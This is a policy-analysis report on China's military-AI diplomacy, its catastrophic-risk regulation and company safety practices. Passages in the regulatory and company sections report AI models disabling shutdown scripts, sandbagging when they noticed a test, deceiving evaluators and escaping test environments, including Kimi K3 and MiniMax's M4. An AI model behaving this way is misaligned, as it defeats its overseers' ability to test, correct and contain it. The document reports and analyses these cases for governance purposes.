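Trump's administration does not seem to have repeated the Lima statement jointly with China. China's list of results from Xi's September 2026 visit, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention AI and nuclear weapons together. The closest the two governments have come is an understanding, described by Bessent after the November meeting in Shenzhen, that people should always be involved in major military decisions. This is broader than the Lima statement because it would include conventional attacks, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The evidence for the understanding is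 Bessent's account.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has set out most of its formal positions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a new protocol.

In 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the earlier protocol on blinding lasers. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* warned that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians and would make wars easier to start. In December 2021 China submitted its first proposal for regulating military AI as a whole, as Xinhua (2021) reported. China asked countries to obey humanitarian law when they develop AI weapons and to prevent an arms race, according to the South China Morning Post.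 In 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that governments must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur", in a speech that MIRI quotes.

Zhang's phrase could apply to any weapon that picks its own human targets. China's technical definition is much narrower. In a working paper for the CCW talks, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

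- **Lethality:** it carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

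*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, interprets the features as cumulative, meaning a weapon is banned only if it has all five. China also wrote that the features "include but [are] not limited to" these five, which leaves room for more conditions. A weapon outside the definition would still have to be secure, reliable, manageable and lawful.

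Israel's Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, shows how much the definition leaves out. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars. The drone circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes, without anyone approving that particular target. It is clearly lethal, arguably autonomous after launch, and arguably meets the third condition too if the crew cannot call it back. But it is acceptable under China's definition because it attacks only radars, rather than killing regardless of target, and does not learn new abilities.

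Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it might turn on their own soldiers and they could not stop it. China would therefore give up almost nothing by banning such weapons. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* say the definition is restrictive and sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. The Chinese delegates these researchers interviewed did not think it was narrow, because they expected technology to advance quickly towards weapons with no human involvement. Their answer is reasonable for autonomy and learning, which are both becoming easier to build, but it does not explain why governments should ban only weapons that are also unstoppable and indiscriminate.

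### Signatures and votes

Outside the CCW, the main forum is a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States wrote its own political declaration that year and invited other countries to join. The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Text or vote | Main content | China | United States |
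|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | General call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Standards for testing, training and oversight | Did not join | Led it |
| Assembly committee, November 2023 | Asks for a UN report on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed blueprint, including human control in nuclear decisions | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
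| Assembly committee, November 2024 | Talks in New York open to all countries | Did not oppose | For |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Asks the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Practical steps for governing military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Assembly committee, October 2026 | Asks the CCW to move to negotiations | Did not oppose | Against |

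"Did not oppose" means that China did not vote against; it may have voted in favour or abstained. The first committee vote was 164 to 5, with China one of eight abstainers, according to the United Nations. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the next year's vote was 161 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed.

The library entry for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the vote as 164 to 6, with seven abstentions. It also lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, which must be a mistake because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

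In Seoul, China refused to endorse a blueprint under which humans would control both the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out. Two months later in Lima, it accepted human control over the decision alone. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, but it evidently found the narrower wording easier to accept.

The United States has changed its position much more than China has. It supported the first two summit texts and the first two resolutions, then turned against the resolutions after Trump returned to office. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two more committee resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The committee approved the nuclear one by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.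 The US vote against it made American support for the Lima principle look less firm, although a government can accept human control without wanting the UN to discuss its command systems.

In September 2026 a CCW expert group of nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises.

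The dispute continued at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Most governments there wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol, but Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so the delegates replaced it with "elaborate". The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). Both accounts name Russia and the United States, but not China, as opponents of a treaty mandate. This is not good evidence that China wanted the treaty, since a country with doubts can stay quiet while others block it.

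### Military crises and AI incidents

In September 2026 the Chinese and American armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China announced this agreement separately from the channel for AI incidents. ABC News noted that the Chinese statement gave few details.

The memorandum is meant for crises between armed forces, such as a collision between warships, whatever technology is involved. The AI channel grew out of Bessent's economic talks with He Lifeng. The obvious choice would be the military contacts if a Chinese naval drone mistakenly fired on an American ship in the South China Sea, and the AI channel if a company's AI agent broke into a hospital network. A cyberattack by a military AI system could fall under both, or each office might assume the other was dealing with it.

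China and the United States already have military telephone lines and rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but China has sometimes refused to talk. It cancelled talks between military commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries restored most contacts after Xi and Biden met that November. A memorandum could help by setting out when each side should call, but China has tended to cut military contacts when relations are worst and both sides most need them.

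Neither arrangement clearly provides for regular talks about how the two armed forces use AI. In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for a pragmatic dialogue between the two countries on this subject (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Such a dialogue would let officers explain, for example, how an autonomous patrol boat is supposed to behave when another ship comes close.

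### Why China holds back

One explanation is that China wants to keep its own forces free to use AI. Its military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and it is investing heavily in drones and other uncrewed weapons. The Lieber Institute points out that China's definition leaves considerable scope for autonomy, even though its diplomats repeatedly emphasise human control. China also endorsed the general text in The Hague but not the more detailed one in Seoul, which is consistent with this explanation.

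Another explanation is that China objects less to limits on military AI than to who writes them. It had good reason to distrust a declaration drafted in Washington while the United States was restricting its access to chips. In a paper for the CCW's 2025 meeting, China (2025) called the convention's role "irreplaceable". Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, accused the United States of "double standards" on arms control and called for "true multilateralism".

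Distrust of rivals explains China's rejection of the American declaration well, but it doesn't explain China's other decisions. China endorsed the text of the summit in The Hague, even though the summit was outside the UN and its host, the Netherlands, is an American ally that restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China. China also abstained on the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, although every country could vote on them.

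A wish to protect its armed forces explains more of China's choices than a belief that weapons rules belong in the CCW. The CCW gives China a veto, and China's own definition there would exempt nearly every weapon it is likely to build. Chinese diplomats could still make a respectable case for the CCW, because the countries with the strongest armed forces take part, and a treaty without them would miss many of the weapons that matter. The wish to protect their own forces probably explains much of American and Russian policy too.

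### Countries that want a treaty

Many developing countries want binding rules soon. In October 2026, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined four richer countries in proposing to negotiate a protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for rules that "preserve meaningful human control". Egypt wanted a fixed deadline (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Developing countries are not united on this, however, since India voted against the 2023 resolution.

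China is a more promising partner than the United States or Russia for governments that want a treaty. It has supported a binding protocol in principle since 2016, whereas the United States prefers voluntary measures and Russia says existing law is enough. Brazil works with China in BRICS and WAICO, so it has opportunities to press it for more.

The difficulty is what the protocol would prohibit. Under a rule requiring meaningful human control, a government would have to show that a person could make a real judgement about whom or what a weapon attacks. The Harpy's legality would at least be in doubt under that rule, whereas the weapon falls outside China's definition of what should be banned. If the CCW adopted China's definition, the treaty Nigeria and Mexico want would prohibit hardly any weapons.

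They could instead negotiate outside the CCW, in a forum where no single country has a veto. Other governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China has joined neither treaty.

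## How seriously do China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk?

China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously enough to warn about it and plan for it, but they have not yet made companies do much about it. Government experts now describe the dangers in detail, including models that deceive the people testing them. Binding rules for developers still mostly cover content, personal data and user protection. Several Chinese companies tightened their own safety practices in late 2026, mainly because their models had become good at hacking.

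### What leaders have said

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to have the "ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI quotes him. He also asked for "risk warning and response mechanisms", so China had raised the idea of early warning three years before Xi proposed it. But Zhang was addressing foreign governments, so his speech is weak evidence of what Party leaders worry about privately.

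Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang is far more senior, since he sits on the seven-member committee that runs the Party. At Davos in January 2025 he said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore, and he proposed rules made through the UN as the remedy. Agreeing with him doesn't require believing that a model might ever act against its developers.

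The Politburo's study session that April was the first meeting that the Party's two dozen or so top leaders had devoted to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The session is better evidence than what was said at Davos because the leaders were talking to each other, although outsiders saw only a summary. In July Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that humanity should always control AI, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports. A year later Xi himself used the term "loss of control" at the conference, three years after an ambassador had given the warning. It was his first known public use of the term about AI in particular.

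Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is worried about a different danger, that foreigners will use a powerful model against China. On 13 September 2026 he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This danger doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, and it gives Beijing a reason to strengthen its own AI as well as to restrain it.

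State media tend to accept that the risks are real but distrust Americans who raise them. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China. A Chinese researcher responded in Global Times that such arguments made safety a tool of rivalry (Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

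### Lu, Arcesati and "inherent and secondary risks"

Specialists disagree about how much Xi's speech meant. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that it marked a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai, a few days after discussing it at some length at a national science conference. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models have caught up. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote and regulate only how people used AI. She leaves open whether the shift is sincere and whether action will follow.

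Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS is more doubtful. She thinks neither the speech nor other signals from Beijing make it clear that the leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. She points to an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, which leans towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Most Western researchers who talk about loss of control mean a system that does not do what people want. Under the wider idea, people would also lose control if judges let a model write all their verdicts, even if the model did exactly what the court wanted.

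Lu and Arcesati are partly answering different questions, since Lu judges how much priority the leaders give to safety and Arcesati judges which danger they have in mind. Arcesati did see Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" as one hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

The standards committee TC260 has issued an AI safety governance framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of China's Cyberspace Administration. The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), defines inherent risks as those that come from defects in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities. It classes misuse and failures in use separately, as application risks (应用). Its secondary risks include AI's possible escape from human control, along with effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics.

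Xi's call for attention to "inherent" risks is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it first seems, because he was using an established official term. "Inherent" was already one of the risk categories in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). The category also includes invented facts, biased training data and foreign export controls, because TC260 counts a cut in the supply of chips as a risk to AI safety. Someone worried only about American sanctions could sincerely call for attention to inherent risks.

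"Loss of control" is a broad term too. A bulletin from Tsinghua CISS defines it as a situation in which a system does not pursue the goals people expect, or people cannot effectively supervise and stop it. But the bulletin also quotes TC260's 2025 framework, which uses the same Chinese word for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons spreading beyond existing controls, even though the people misusing the model would be in full control of it.

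The rest of the 2026 framework is much better evidence that Chinese officials understand alignment risk the way researchers do. TC260 warns that a model may acquire computer permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether it develops beyond their ability to predict and control it.

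TC260 has become more specific about catastrophic risk each year. In 2024 it said only that nobody could rule out a future AI that copied itself and competed with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden jump in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this change a "major leap" in China Daily, because the aim was now to keep AI under human control as well as to prevent particular harms.

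The 2026 text also follows Xi closely. Two months after his speech, TC260 adopted his call to strengthen risk awareness as a guiding principle and repeated his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. Officials who work on deceptive models can now cite his speech to justify doing more, though the overlap does not prove that Xi has thought about such models.

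### What the law requires

The framework is not legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a useful guide to how Chinese policy experts think, and said it could foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 recommended measures in that version, such as keeping a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

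China's binding AI rules are strict, but they focus on risks other than catastrophe. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, personal data and users' rights. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register. A standard used in the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "socialist core values", which could include an explanation of how to challenge one-party rule. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The listed risks do not include a model's ability to copy itself or deceive its testers.

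The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. This exemption makes sense for rules about what citizens read, but less for rules to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous agent could escape from a laboratory months before its planned release.

| Measure | Main subject | Status | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Content, data and users' rights | Binding for public services | Hardly covered |
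| Labelling rules (2025) | Marking AI-generated material | Binding | Not covered |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Addiction, children and emotional harm | Binding | Not covered |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment (in force 2026) | General support for AI and its safety | Law, but no new duties for developers | Not specifically covered |
| Emergency response guide (2025) | Classifying and handling AI incidents | Voluntary | Not explicit |
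| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour | Government guidance | Partly covered |
| Safety framework 3.0 (September 2026) | The whole range of AI risks | Voluntary | Covered in detail |

Chinese regulators have written precise rules for AI companions. Providers must have a security assessment at launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must also remind users to take a break after two hours, according to a legal blog at the University of Cologne. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. China has no comparable threshold for when developers must test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons.

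China's emergency planning for AI is at an early stage. Its revised national emergency plan mentioned AI safety in February 2025. That September, TC260 published a guide that sorts AI incidents into four severity levels, but it does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guide would be more useful for a large data leak than for a model that had copied itself abroad. Concordia also found that the Cybersecurity Law amendment was mainly a signal of AI's importance.

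The guidelines on agents come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies asked developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also said users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

Courts could also make developers more careful. Yablonskaya (2026) writes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that under a recent Supreme People's Court opinion, someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when the software is more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to supervise their agents, but lawsuits come only after the damage, so they are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

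Officials admit that testing is incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of a state research institute on internet policy described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The mixture is sensible, but the outside assessment is optional under current standards. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a safety benchmark the state began building in July deals with more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and invented facts.

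The European Union requires more of frontier developers than China does. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is treated as posing a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts research before a model reaches the market, so it has some of the same weakness as China's rules on unreleased models. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* contrasts China, which has rapidly introduced checks before deployment, with America, which relies on voluntary commitments. That is fair for content and labelling, but for catastrophic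 risk China too relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

China proposed its own compute threshold in the draft export controls of October 2026, but the threshold would determine who abroad may obtain a model rather than whether the model is safe to build or use at home.

This may change. Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry said in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. In November officials described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of reports by Bloomberg and others. The summary found no timetable.

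### What companies do

Few of the 17 Chinese companies that signed the domestic safety commitments have explained how they would keep them. In July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority.

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on managing systemic AI risk on 3 December 2026. The company wrote that the most advanced models may already be able to cause "systemic" harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). It will assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the four that the EU singles out in its code of practice for AI developers, and "systemic risk" is also the EU's term. DeepSeek probably wrote the policy partly with European regulators in mind, in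 which case it would reflect foreign law more than concern among China's leaders.

For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety assessment |
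| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, a sufficient safety margin and a written internal record |

If DeepSeek had a model that was better at hacking than any open-weight model but worse than the best closed American ones, it would be in L2 for cyberattacks, and the committee would have to approve the release of its weights. DeepSeek says it tests such models without the filters its website uses, because users who download the weights do not get them. This is the right way to test an open model, but many of the jailbreak tests that journalists run on chatbots leave the filters on.

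The scheme's weakness is that its L1 and L2 tiers depend on what others have released. If a competitor published a model that could help design a biological weapon, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1. DeepSeek could argue that publishing it added little danger because the stronger model was already available. If every company reasoned this way, the most careless one would set the standard for the rest. Even L1 models must pass a safety assessment. How much this limits the risk depends on how strict the assessment is, which the published summary does not make clear.

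The committee will have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when necessary. China's 2023 rules on ethics committees for sensitive research also require at least seven members. DeepSeek thus appears to have assigned frontier risk to a kind of body the state already recognised. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether such voluntary commitments will survive when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

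Moonshot took a more measurable step by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. A company interested only in appearances would have avoided this loss of performance. However, Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so a determined attacker can train the missing knowledge back in.

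Moonshot had good reason to act, because in August its earlier model, Kimi K3, had got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model that summer because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories were also tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American laboratories slowed their releases. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws and presents GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders. Both accounts can be true, since the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

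In December MiniMax went further by keeping some capabilities of its new model, M4, out of the public version. The company said that in testing M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. It will offer the restricted capabilities only to a few approved research institutions in China. That is a serious precaution, but limiting access to Chinese institutions suggests that MiniMax was also thinking of national advantage or of what regulators would want. Ma reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced new restrictions.

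Independent testing has produced mixed results. Concordia AI monitors models from China and other countries. According to headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. The models' abilities were thus growing faster than companies' progress on either kind of safety.

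### Growth against safety

TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same framework where it warns of machines escaping control. China Media Project argues that in practice, growth usually takes priority over safety. The State Council wants AI to reach 70 per cent penetration of China's economy and society by 2027, and local officials have often ignored safety rules when Beijing demanded growth, as they did with pollution in the 1990s and 2000s. Alex Colville gives the more recent example of Hello, a bicycle-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them by 2027. Late in 2025, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province, although China already had several standards for such vehicles.

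The car-testing example shows how a company in a hurry can get ahead of the rules, but it is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. A city that allows car tests gains jobs and investment, while the danger falls mostly on its own residents. There are fewer large models than local car trials, and the central internet regulator watches them more closely. Local incentives may affect AI mainly in a less visible way, because cities compete to attract AI companies with subsidies and have little reason to press them about unreleased models.

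Colville also notes that official experts gave a commercial reason for the 2025 framework. According to the accompanying commentary, it would help win international trust and lay "the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". This is good evidence that presentation was one motive, but it does not rule out concern about the risks.

Another explanation for weak safety work, which people in the Chinese industry gave Asia Society, is that American chip controls leave laboratories with too little computing power for testing. This is partly convincing, because thorough tests of an agent can require thousands of long runs. But companies decide how to divide the computing power they have, and the shortage does not explain why the government has left so much of the testing optional.

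Official priorities have also shifted. In late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2026 Asia Society still found that regulators cared mainly about politically sensitive content. It predicted that proposals to cooperate against hackers or makers of biological weapons would get further than those about runaway AI. By September, TC260 had made loss of control over AI agents a prominent part of its framework. Most of Chinese companies' recent precautions nevertheless concern hacking, which fits Asia Society's prediction.

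The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are genuinely worried about AI as a threat to state security and their own control, and that their experts have persuaded them to include runaway systems among the dangers. They do not yet seem to have decided that this danger justifies slowing Chinese companies. Most of the US government takes a similar view, and Chinese regulators often publish voluntary standards before binding rules. But Chinese leaders already make companies pass a test for political harms before launch, and they have not required one for catastrophic risk.

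### Telling concern from presentation

More speeches would be weak evidence that China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously, because speeches are easy to give. Export limits would also be inconclusive, because Beijing might impose them simply to keep valuable technology from foreigners.

A binding law would be stronger evidence. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches seriously while Chinese companies have worse safety practices than their American competitors. It suggests that China pass rules at least as strong as SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It also points out that China's rulers have a selfish reason to do so, since an AI catastrophe would harm them too.

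Such a law would need to cover models before release. Regulators would have to know which companies were training the most powerful systems, and have the authority to stop a test that went wrong. They would also need engineers who could examine a model without relying on its developer. CnAISDA did no such testing itself when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. A public budget for independent testing would therefore be a good sign, as would published results that embarrassed a leading Chinese company.

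Enforcement would be the most convincing evidence that China's leaders take catastrophic risk seriously, because it would require a sacrifice. For example, a regulator might find that a new Chinese model hid its abilities during safety tests, and order the company to fix the problem even as it lost customers to an American competitor. China has not publicly done this to any frontier developer. If it did, and cited the danger rather than the model's political answers, its warnings would be hard to dismiss as public relations.

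## How do the two efforts serve China's wider aims, and where do they conflict?

Analysts see five motives behind China's AI diplomacy: limiting catastrophic risk, sharing technology as a responsible power, strengthening governments' authority over AI, winning markets and escaping American chip controls. A government can have all five at once, and much of what China has done fits several of them. China's work with developing countries and its safety discussions with the West support each other in some ways but conflict in others, above all over whether Chinese companies should publish their most capable models.

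### China's four global initiatives

AI is a small part of China's diplomatic programme. Since 2021 Xi has proposed four "global initiatives", and Chinese officials draw on all of them in their work on AI.

| Initiative | Proposed | Main subject | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Development Initiative | September 2021 | International cooperation on development | China proposed an "AI+" cooperation scheme at a meeting on it in 2025 |
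| Global Security Initiative | April 2022 | Settling disputes through dialogue | The 2023 AI initiative repeats its language about "common" security |
| Global Civilization Initiative | March 2023 | Exchanges between cultures | Xi said in 2026 that AI should not erode cultural diversity |
| Global Governance Initiative | September 2025 | Reform of international institutions | China lists AI among its priorities |

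China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains in its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) that developing countries have too little say in international institutions and that governance has gaps in new fields such as AI. The paper's first principle is sovereign equality, which includes each country's right to choose its own political system without outside interference.

Critics in Washington think the programme is meant to change who runs the world. *China's Three Global Initiatives* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the first three initiatives as an attempt to reshape global governance to suit the Communist Party. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid* argues that the fourth completes them. The ministry denies that China wants to overturn the existing order or create "another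 framework outside the current international system". That denial is harder to accept now that WAICO exists outside the UN, although China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN.

The United States has made China's task easier by leaving UN bodies where developing countries do much of their routine work on economic policy. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists among them the UN's regional commissions for Africa, Latin America and Asia, UNCTAD (its trade and development agency), and its Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which Chinese diplomats have led since 2007. American officials will no longer be there to answer China's arguments.

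Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes a very large Chinese delegation and almost no senior Americans at the AI for Good conference in Geneva in July 2026. In a side room, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries how open models could help their economies. The Group of Friends of Global Governance, which China set up in 2025, hosted the meeting.

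The United States is only partly absent, and its absence does not guarantee that China will succeed. Microsoft, Google and Meta all attended the Geneva conference, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN standards agency that runs it, is not on the White House's list of organizations to leave. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The treaty won little support, even from countries that wanted binding rules.

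### Sharing as a responsible power

China says AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless the countries that have it share it. Its Foreign Ministry calls China a "provider of public goods". In Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), Wang Yan of Xinjiang University says China can use AI to deepen cooperation with its neighbours and build a shared future with them. Wang answers the charge that this is only a soft-power exercise by pointing to training places, planned centres and cheap open models. Those benefits do not depend on China's motives, since an accurate flood warning is just as useful to a family in Djibouti even if Beijing wants something in return.

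If sharing were China's main motive, it would give most where the need was greatest and accept some disadvantage to itself. In its safety talks, it would share test results and accident reports as readily as models. The donated weather system in Djibouti fits that motive well. The rest of the aid is modest, and the ministry sets China a low standard in its concept paper. It asks developed countries to provide more public goods, but asks developing countries, a group in which China includes itself, only to "do their best".

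Open models are worth far more to other countries than the aid, but Alvin Graylin, one of the specialists who reported on WAIC for Asia Society, concluded that companies publish them more for commercial than political reasons. Text-based AI earns Chinese laboratories little at home, so they depend increasingly on customers abroad. On safety, Chinese experts publish detailed frameworks that anyone can use, but MiniMax has, perhaps prudently, reserved the most dangerous abilities of its newest model for Chinese institutions.

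### Strengthening governments' authority

Basu argues that China wants international AI rules to entrench state control, as its rules at home do. He compares this with how the United States once shaped internet governance to suit its own values and companies. In his view, China's UN diplomacy and its exports and training complement each other, because the diplomacy makes China's approach respectable while the exports and training give it material power.

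In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues that an organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually determine what governments regard as good practice. In his view, WAICO need not replace any existing body, because its members can promote what they learn there in more influential ones. On safety, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

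Chinese officials openly defend each government's right to govern AI in its own way, but deny that this harms its citizens.

If this explanation is right, China would put sovereignty ahead of individual rights in texts for developing countries and train their officials in its methods. With the West, it would prefer talks between governments, resist foreign inspectors and treat political content as a safety problem. China's principles and its domestic tests for chatbots closely fit these predictions.

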